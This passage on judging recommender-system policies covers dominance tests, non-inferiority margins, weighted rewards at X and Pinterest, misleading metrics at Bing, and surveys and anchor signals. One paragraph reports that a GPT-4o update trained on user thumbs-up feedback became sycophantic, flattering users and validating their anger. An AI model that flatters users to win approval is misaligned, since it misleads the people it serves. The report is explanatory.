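The fall in dismissals is useful evidence because the new training didn't use them. A model trained to avoid dislikes might reduce dislikes without making anyone happier, but this is less likely if dismissals fall too. Penalising the model for recommending disliked items also mattered more than giving it past dislikes as an input. With the input alone, the dislike rate fell by only 0.34%, which was not statistically significant.

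If more viewers is better, neither policy strictly dominates the other, because the new one has fewer dislikes but also fewer viewers. Wang and colleagues say the changes they report are significant at the 95% level, so the fall in viewers probably isn't due to chance.

A non-inferiority margin can change this verdict. If the interval is symmetric around −0.14% and excludes zero, it can't extend below −0.28%. With a margin of 0.3%, the new policy is therefore non-inferior on viewers and better on the other three metrics, so it dominates. With a margin of 0.1%, it fails the non-inferiority test on viewers and does not dominate. The verdict depends on whether the team decided beforehand that losing one viewer in 700 was acceptable.

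On the platform's immersive feed, the same change reduced dislikes by 1.10%. According to a model that estimates satisfaction, satisfied viewing did not change and unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%. These results are consistent with dominance, but the researchers don't report the number of viewers on that feed. In a separate experiment there, they trained the recommender to avoid items that users had skipped. Their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, but they don't report dislikes. The published metrics differ between experiments, and a policy that dominates on some metrics may not dominate on all of them.

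### Problems that margins create

Two policies can't dominate each other under the strict definition, but they can when the test allows margins. Suppose policy F gets 0.5% more clicks than the baseline, 0.5% fewer likes and the same number of dislikes, and the margin for every metric is 1%. F is better on clicks and non-inferior on the rest. But the baseline is better than F on likes and non-inferior on the rest, so a large enough experiment would support both claims. The outcome would depend on which policy the team had called the baseline.

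Small losses can also add up. If a team launches twenty policies in a row and each lowers likes by 0.5%, every launch can pass with a 1% margin, but likes end up about 9.5% lower. A team could catch this by occasionally testing the current policy against one from a year earlier, with the same margins.

Spotify's full rule guards against some of this. Beyond the basic conditions, it requires that no metric be significantly worse and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether the two groups are the sizes that random assignment should have produced. In a large experiment, F's drop in likes would be significant, so the rule would block the launch. It would also block Wang and colleagues' homepage policy if the number of viewers were on the list of metrics and its decline remained significant at the stricter level the rule uses when there are many tests.

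The extra checks give a good policy more ways to fail by chance. If the team allows these checks a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, each of the main tests in the three-metric example needs about 96% power instead of 95%. The rule also means that a policy with a tiny real decline can pass in a moderate-sized experiment and fail in a very large one. That is reasonable if the team wants strict dominance and accepts margins only because its data are limited, but less so if the margin represents a loss the team is willing to accept.

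### Other reports of engagement and negative feedback

*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) also describes a live test with both kinds of signal, in which positive feedback rose while explicit dislikes and requests for fewer similar videos fell. Among people who used the service least, the number of active users was below the baseline at first but eventually exceeded it by more than 0.15%. If the team had stopped the test early and treated activity in this group as a guardrail, it might have rejected the policy.

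In a more recent example, *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system for modelling negative feedback raised average watch time on a video platform by 6.2% and reduced the rate of fast skips by 9.4%. Both changes are good, but they overlap, because a person who quickly skips a video adds almost nothing to watch time, so fewer fast skips will usually mean more watch time. Two metrics that record much the same behaviour provide less evidence than two that could easily have moved in opposite directions. An explicit dislike rate would have been a more independent check.

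### When the watched metrics improve and the product gets worse

Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing in which a bug caused users to see very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives measured progress by query share and revenue, so the version with the bug dominated the normal version on their metrics.

People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. Neither a larger sample nor a margin would have helped, because both metrics really had risen.

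To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't distinguish the two versions. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall could mean that people found their answers faster or gave up. The researchers therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They would accept a change that raised revenue only if it didn't harm measures such as this one.

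We don't know whether the new metric, sessions per user, would have caught the bug, because its value during the bug was not reported. It might have needed more time than the experiment allowed, since people don't abandon a search engine after one bad day. But it does address the actual fault, which was that the company treated the wrong direction of change in queries as an improvement.

In another Bing experiment, engineers added code that ran when someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, but the recorded number of clicks went up. Browsers sometimes lose a click record when a person moves to the next page before the browser has sent it, and a delay leaves more time to send it. The system was therefore probably recording more of the clicks people were already making. A recommender policy that made clicks easier to record could likewise appear to dominate another.

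OpenAI had a similar failure with chatbot feedback in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses as a reward signal. A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals, then found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. It concluded that user feedback had probably contributed to the problem and that its A/B tests had lacked the signals needed to detect it.

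### Fixed weights at Facebook and X

The main alternative to dominance is a scalar reward. Bing combines revenue, sessions per user and several other components into a single measure for deciding experiments, which its engineers call an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues note that developing such a measure usually takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that a large company may be too diverse for one measure to suffice. Experimenters can also find it hard to see why a complicated score has changed.

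Facebook once counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Under that rule, ten more angry reactions would outweigh the loss of 49 likes, even if the readers were angry about being shown the post.

X gives negative weights to negative feedback. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company's August 2026 release includes the parameters that weigh different signals, and that outside researchers reviewed the code beforehand. X withheld the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ranking model predicts about sixty outcomes for each post, such as a like or a report.

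A large weight on a rare reaction may have only a modest effect. Suppose likes outnumbered "not interested" responses by about 99 to 1, as they outnumber dislikes among VK's viewers. With the August weights (0.5 for a like and −43 for "not interested"), an average showing would gain about 0.0143 points from likes and lose about 0.0125 from "not interested". The two amounts would be close because the weight on "not interested" is 86 times as large as the weight on a like, which roughly offsets the difference in frequency.

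X's weights can also be applied to policy D, which gets 4 more likes, 3 more dislikes and 10 more clicks than the baseline per thousand showings. If we treat a dislike as "not interested", D gains 2 points for likes and loses 129 for dislikes. It would score higher than the baseline only if each click were worth more than 12.7 points, or about 25 likes. Few teams would value a click that highly, so most teams using these weights would reject D. X's weights are for ranking posts, however, and a company might reasonably use different ones to decide which policy to launch.

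Negative weights also give users some control. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of the high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula because people could improve their feeds by telling the system what they didn't want.

A fixed weight for each kind of reaction still treats all reactions of that kind as equally valuable. X seems to have found this inadequate for replies. Mick reports that a later version of its code includes a label for posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description, predicted replies to such a post don't count towards its rank. He couldn't confirm that the feature's final switch was on. The same code gives 20 points for a reply between people who follow each other, while the August weight for an ordinary reply was 5. Exceptions like these bring the weights closer to what each reaction means, but someone has to notice each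 problem and choose a new number.

### Pinterest's adjustable weight

Pinterest has a system that lets staff choose among several trade-offs without training a new model for each. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe how it works on the Homefeed, a personalised page of pictures and links called Pins.

An existing model scores about 2,000 candidate Pins for each request by taking a weighted sum of its predictions. The new system changes two of the weights, those for saves and related-Pin impressions (showings of a Pin in the context of related Pins). Each of these two weights has seven possible values, so there are 49 combinations. Pinterest chose combinations at random for up to 1.25% of requests and recorded what happened. From these records, a learner estimates the probability that a request leads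 to at least one save (Q_save) and the probability that it leads to at least one related-Pin impression (Q_related) for each combination.

For each request, the system then picks the combination that maximises

α × Q_related + (1 − α) × Q_save

Here α is an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, not the significance level. Raising it favours related-Pin impressions over saves. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values of α on records from a separate week and discarded every policy that another dominated. This check is useful when the estimates of Q are imperfect. With perfect estimates, every α strictly between 0 and 1 would give a non-dominated policy, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum.

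Because the combinations were chosen at random, the researchers can evaluate the new policy by averaging the results of only those records in which the random combination matches the one the policy would have chosen. About one record in 49 should match. This method is a simple form of importance weighting that gives matching records equal weight and the rest zero.

Three of the policies then ran live for two weeks, each on 1% of Homefeed traffic. "Successful sessions" are visits with at least one key positive action.

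| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related-Pin impressions, predicted | Related-Pin impressions, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The policy with α = 0.24 dominates the production baseline on all three live point estimates. The other two policies are incomparable with the baseline, because they increase saves but slightly reduce the other two metrics.

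Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-Pin impressions between the predicted and live results, and they argue that the offline frontier is a good guide to live performance. It ranked the three policies correctly. But a correlation stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount, while such an error can change a dominance verdict, which depends on whether each change is above or below zero. At α = 0.21, the policy was predicted to dominate production, but the live estimate for related-Pin impressions was slightly negative, though the difference may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also write that they tested only policies with no predicted loss on either objective, but their table lists a predicted loss of 0.30% for α = 0.17.

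The errors were larger when each of three groups of users had its own α. In the group that neither saved nor visited often, the balanced policy was expected to increase saves by 3.12% but reduced them by 1.42%. Across all users, the same policy increased saves by 0.36%, related-Pin impressions by 0.28% and successful sessions by 0.02%. It therefore dominated production on the overall point estimates, even though that group saved less.

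In another comparison, the researchers applied the average of the weights their system chose to every request. The personalised system did better than these fixed weights on all three metrics (+0.12% against −0.24% for saves, +0.21% against +0.07% for related-Pin impressions and +0.11% against +0.02% for successful sessions, all relative to production). This is another case of dominance on point estimates, and it suggests that the benefit came from matching the weights to each request rather than from better global weights.

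Neither objective, saves or related-Pin impressions, measures dislike. The company monitors negative feedback as a guardrail during its experiments, but Zhou and colleagues don't publish those results. A policy on the frontier could therefore have annoyed more people than another policy with the same scores on both objectives. A rise in related-Pin impressions may also be ambiguous, like a rise in Bing's queries. A person might keep looking because she is enjoying herself or because she hasn't found what she wanted.

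### The exchange rate behind a decision

A scalar reward ranks any two policies, apart from exact ties, but it requires an exchange rate between the metrics. For Wang and colleagues' homepage policy, that rate is the number of viewers worth losing to prevent one person from dismissing an item. The threshold at which the policy becomes worthwhile depends on the base rates, which they don't publish. If a service had a million viewers and 10,000 of them dismissed something, the policy would lose 1,400 viewers and have 205 fewer dismissers, so it would be worthwhile only if preventing one dismisser was worth more than about 7 viewers. If 100,000 people dismissed something, the threshold would be about 0.7.

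When neither policy dominates, choosing between them implies an exchange rate between the metrics. At Pinterest, moving from α = 0.17 to α = 0.24 reduced growth in saves by 1.60 percentage points and increased growth in related-Pin impressions by 0.51 points. If we ignore successful sessions, someone who prefers α = 0.24 values a point of related-Pin impressions at more than about 3.1 points of saves, and someone who prefers α = 0.17 values it at less.

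A non-inferiority margin also implies an exchange rate. With a 1% margin on likes, a team that is sure of its measurements would accept a 0.9% loss of likes for any detectable gain in clicks but refuse a 1.1% loss even if clicks doubled. With a scalar reward, the team could treat those two losses as nearly the same, which is closer to how most people would see them. But a very large gain in clicks, which clickbait can easily produce, could then outweigh almost any increase in dislikes. The team can limit this risk by using the scalar reward to choose only among policies that pass a non-inferiority test on dislikes.

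## Surveys, labels and anchor signals: measuring part of the missing reward

Researchers can measure some of the missing reward by asking people how satisfied they are, having people judge a sample of items, or using one signal with a clear meaning to interpret the others.

### Clicks on disliked news

Maghakian and colleagues cite *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) as evidence that people click on articles they dislike. This laboratory study of mobile news reading measured how much people liked articles before reading them, after reading them and at the end of the task. Clicks did not align with these preferences, which often changed between stages.

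Maghakian and colleagues take two different figures from this study. In the conference paper, they cite the 15% click rate mentioned earlier for strongly disliked articles. In the workshop paper, they write that users disliked half of the content they clicked on, both in this study and in a study of Spotify listening sessions.

The two figures could both be right. Suppose readers see 200 articles, strongly dislike 80 of them and click on 12 of those 80 (15%). If they click on 60 articles in total, including those 12 and another 18 that they mildly dislike, half of their clicks are on articles they dislike.

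Neither figure shows that a click is evidence of dissatisfaction, because we also need to know what people think of the articles they don't click on. If readers dislike half of the articles they click on but would dislike 70% of the others, a click is still evidence of satisfaction.

In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 32 people each browsed four lists of 15 articles, and the final questionnaire included articles they had seen but not clicked on. Three experts had labelled every article as high or low quality, and the researchers balanced the two kinds by topic and position.

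Readers clicked on 209 of the 576 low-quality articles shown (36%) and 422 of the 1,344 high-quality ones (31%). The researchers attribute this partly to the low-quality articles' more persuasive headlines. The gap is modest evidence, because it is only about two standard errors even if we treat all 1,920 showings as independent. The effect of quality on enjoyment is clearer. The correlation between a reader's rating of an article's quality and how much she liked it was 0.33 before she read it and 0.82 afterwards.

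At these click rates, a policy that doubled the share of low-quality articles from 30% to 60% would raise the overall click rate from 32.9% to 34.3%. If clicks were the only metric, the new policy would dominate the old one. Adding reading time as a second metric might prevent this, because people spent less time on low-quality articles and read less of them.

*Between Clicks and Satisfaction* also shows how a small study can improve a metric applied to all users. Lu, Zhang and Ma trained a model to predict whether a person liked an article they had clicked on, using reading behaviour, article quality and context. Replacing clicks with these predictions in the click-through rate made the metric a significantly better guide to satisfaction with a whole list.

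Clicks also depend on how a service displays an article. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), top-ranked articles received 17.8% of clicks and bottom-ranked ones 7.8%. Articles shown with the most likes received 21%, and those shown with the fewest received 7.2%. On a service that shows like counts, a rise in likes could therefore cause a later rise in clicks, which would not be independent evidence of satisfaction.

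### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the same three values as the latent reward in IGL-P(3).

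People rated tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

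Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. That feed therefore dominates the chronological one if the metrics are time spent and average stated preference. If we add stated preference for political tweets as a third metric, neither feed dominates the other. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to users' stated preferences, but that conclusion fits the result for political tweets better than the overall result.

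The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was bound to score well on stated preference because they used the same ratings to choose the tweets, so the other outcomes are more informative. This feed made readers happier and less angry than the engagement-based one. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from readers' political opponents. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other side.

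The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to judge tweets they might normally scroll past. Each participant also answered questions about roughly twenty tweets, so fatigue may have affected their answers, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks.

### Starting from a button with a known meaning

Platforms rarely have survey answers for individual items. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes using one explicit signal, called an anchor, to estimate what the other signals mean. The paper applies this method to Twitter notifications, where users could press "See less often".

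Their model has two latent states. The user either values the notification (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). They assume that nobody who values a notification presses the button, which makes it similar to the "definitely negative" signal in IGL-P(3). They also make three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user has done, her probability of pressing the button depends on whether she values the notification.
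- Pressing the button doesn't influence any other recorded behaviour.
- Once she has pressed it, knowing whether she also clicked or opened the notification gives no further information about whether she valued it.

The method also requires knowing how often users click on notifications they value and on notifications they don't. Twitter had sent some notifications at random and chosen others with an algorithm. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the others. They also assumed that users responded to notifications they valued in the same way in both groups, and likewise for notifications they didn't value.

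As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people click on 2% of random notifications and 5% of algorithmic ones. The click rate is then 2% for unvalued notifications and must be 8% for valued ones, because the average of 2% and 8% is 5%.

Among 10 million algorithmic notifications, people value 5 million and click on 400,000 of those. They click on 100,000 of the 5 million that they don't value. If people also press "See less often" on 2,000 of the notifications they click, all 2,000 must be among the 100,000 that they don't value, so they press the button on 2% of those 100,000.

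Suppose 50,000 people click a notification and then reply, and 100 of them press the button. If 2% of the people who didn't value the notification press the button, those 100 presses represent 5,000 people. The other 45,000 valued it, so a reply indicates value with probability 90%.

In general, for any pattern of behaviour b,

P(V = 0 | b) = P(button | b) / P(button | V = 0, b)

This applies the earlier emission-rate calculation separately to each kind of behaviour. In the Twitter model, the denominator depends only on whether the user saw the notification in her notifications tab, clicked on it there or opened it from her phone's home screen.

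With three days of real data, the model estimated that a user valued a notification with probability 0.65 if she clicked on it, 0.77 if she watched its video and 0.93 if she replied. It also learned from combinations of signals. A long stay in the app raised the probability to 0.91 if she had opened the notification from the home screen, but the probability was only 0.64 if she had clicked on it in the tab, where she was already using the app. A simple weighted sum would give the long stay the same weight in both cases.

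The results depend heavily on the model's structure. When Milli, Belli and Hardt left out the effect of clicking and opening on use of the "See less often" button, the estimate for a click fell from 0.65 to 0.32. Since the model starts from a probability of 0.5, a click then counted as evidence against value. People were more likely to press the button after looking at the tweet, probably because they needed to see it before judging it, and a model that leaves out this effect treats looking as a sign of dislike.

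The researchers preferred the full model partly because its results matched their expectations, for example that a reply is stronger evidence than a click. They didn't compare its estimates with survey answers, though they recommend doing so. They warn that likes would make a poor anchor on Twitter, because people use them to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

### Using an anchor to compare two policies

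Milli, Belli and Hardt's method can be extended to compare policies, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose people who don't value a notification press "See less often" 1% of the time if they clicked on it and 0.1% of the time if they didn't. If a new policy gets more clicks than the old one but also more presses of the button, neither policy dominates the other on those metrics.

| Per 100,000 notifications | Old policy | New policy |
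|---|---|---|
| Presses after a click | 50 | 58 |
| Presses without a click | 35 | 30 |
| All presses | 85 | 88 |
| Estimated unvalued, clicked | 5,000 | 5,800 |
| Estimated unvalued, not clicked | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| Estimated unvalued, total | 40,000 | 35,800 |

The new policy is better according to the anchor model, which estimates that users value 64.2% of the policy's notifications, up from 60%. Button presses rose only because users clicked on a larger share of the notifications they didn't value, and users who click are more likely to press the button.

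With so few presses, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if we knew the two press rates exactly, we would need about 1.5 million notifications per policy for the difference to reach two standard errors. The comparison is also valid only if the press rates are the same under both policies, which we can't confirm from the logs.

We can't also assume, as Milli, Belli and Hardt do for their two datasets, that value alone explains every difference in behaviour. If two policies differed only in how many notifications people valued, the better one would get more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes, so it would dominate. If two policies are incomparable, and not just by chance, either something else has changed or two levels of value are too few. In the example, the new policy makes notifications that people don't value more tempting, raising the share they click from 12.5% to 16%.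 Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

### Trading views for video quality

Labels can also measure an outcome that users may not report. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied the trade-off between engagement and quality for 39,817 YouTube videos. Other researchers had trained a model on hand-labelled videos to estimate the probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. The paper's quality score is 0.95 minus this probability, and its engagement score is log((1 + views)/100,000).

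For each value of α between 0 and 1, their policy promotes a video if

(1 − α) × engagement + α × quality ≥ 0

Raising α puts more weight on quality and moves the policy along the frontier. From the policy with the most engagement, a 1.1% gain in average quality requires giving up 0.1% of engagement. At α = 0.8, a further 0.3% gain in quality requires giving up 5.2% of engagement. The engagement lost per 1% of quality gained therefore rises from about 0.09% to about 17%.

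A strict dominance test would not recommend even the first trade, because engagement falls slightly. A team with a non-inferiority margin of 0.5% on engagement would accept the first trade and reject the second. Most people would probably agree with both decisions, whatever exact weight they gave to quality.

Because the engagement score uses a logarithm of views, these percentages are not percentages of views. A video with 10 million views scores only twice as high as one with 1 million. The views were also recorded while YouTube was already recommending the videos, so they don't show how viewers would respond to a new policy. The quality score covers only conspiracy theories, so a dull or misleading video on another subject can score well.

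### How errors in a score move the frontier

Errors in a learned score cause two problems. The policy promotes some of the wrong videos, so it achieves less than a policy with perfect scores would. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss in the weighted objective is at most

(1 − α) × average engagement error + α × average quality error

At α = 0.8, an average quality error of 0.1 can cause a loss of up to 0.08, while an engagement error of the same size can cause a loss of only 0.02. A team that gives quality more weight therefore needs a more accurate quality score.

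The second problem is that a team may use the same faulty score to judge the result. Suppose policy A beats policy B on engagement and has a predicted quality of 0.82, against 0.80 for B, so A appears to dominate. If the score overrates A's videos by 0.05 but is accurate for B's, A's true quality is 0.77 and the two policies are incomparable. Such errors are likely when a policy selects videos for their high scores, because some of those videos score highly only by mistake.

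Rolf and colleagues checked their frontier on 541 videos that people had labelled by hand. The policies did somewhat better than predicted, and the predicted and actual curves had similar shapes. But the quality model was trained on the same labels, so the researchers call the check "likely optimistic". The check also can't measure small gains in quality precisely, because a percentage estimated from 541 yes-or-no labels has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, although comparing two policies on the same videos reduces this.

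In an experiment by Rolf and colleagues, the aim was to choose abalone, a kind of shellfish, that were profitable to catch and old enough to harvest sustainably. The policies still offered a useful trade-off with 33 training examples, but with 16 the sustainability score was so inaccurate that giving it any weight made the catch less sustainable. Rolf and colleagues note that a team can detect errors this large by testing the score on labelled examples kept out of training.

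### Who answers, and what they say

Surveys avoid the ambiguity of clicks, but not everyone answers them. In the earlier example of outspoken and quiet users, a new policy got 10% more likes while the share of showings that satisfied users fell from 15% to 12%. If both groups were equally likely to answer, about 1,600 answers per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

Outspoken users are ten times as likely as quiet ones to press like. If they were also ten times as likely to answer the survey, it would show satisfaction rising from 10.9% to 12% when satisfaction had fallen, because most answers would come from the group that benefited. The survey would show a fall only if outspoken users were less than four times as likely to answer as quiet ones. A team should therefore invite a random sample, try hard to reach people who don't respond, and compare the respondents' recorded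 behaviour with everyone else's.

Even a small survey can help a team interpret button presses. If quiet users report satisfaction on 20% of showings and press like on 1%, their emission rate for likes is 5%. The team can estimate a separate rate for each group and use it to correct the much larger logs. This would also help with dislike buttons, which some people use far more than others. The anchor method alone doesn't correct for this difference, because it would count ten presses by an outspoken group as more dissatisfaction than one press by an equally dissatisfied quiet group.

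People's answers may also differ from what they would choose in practice. In *Expressive News Preferences*, an experiment with 1,280 Americans, participants chose headlines about gun control. They picked significantly more headlines that agreed with their views when they didn't expect to read the articles. With no article to read, some may have used the choice to express an identity. This could partly explain why fewer of the highest-rated tweets in the Twitter audit came from political opponents, though those participants had seen the tweets they were rating.

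Researchers are still studying the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, combine surveys and interviews with exercises in which young adults curate a news feed. When answers and behaviour disagree, either can mislead. Dana may say she wants serious news because it sounds better, or click on gossip that she later regrets reading. Asking her soon after she reads an article at least gives her a specific article to judge, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal.

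### Subscription renewals and other long-term outcomes

Maghakian and colleagues suggested checking whether users renew their subscriptions. Renewing costs money, and every subscriber has to decide whether to do it, including those who never press a button or answer a survey. A team that randomly assigns subscribers to two policies can compare renewal rates without knowing anyone's emission rate.

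However, the test is slow and needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 80% to 79%, a team needs about 20,000 subscribers per policy and must wait until their subscriptions come up for renewal. For a free product such as Windows Spotlight, the team would need to measure another outcome, such as whether people turn the feature off.

People also renew for reasons other than satisfaction. Dana might keep a subscription because her friends use the service or because she forgets to cancel. These reasons affect both groups equally in a randomised experiment, but they make renewals less sensitive to changes in satisfaction. A policy could also keep people subscribed by changing what they want, as in the example of Bob and conspiracy theories.

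The Twitter audit gives some reason for caution about retention. Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers felt happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier by 0.27. The audit didn't measure whether these readers returned to Twitter, so it can't show that anger kept them there.

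A company with records of many past experiments could test the dominance rule directly. It could find the pairs of policies in which one dominated the other on clicks, likes and dislikes, then count how often the dominating policy also had the higher renewal rate. If that happened in nearly every pair, the company would have good reason to trust early dominance results on that service.
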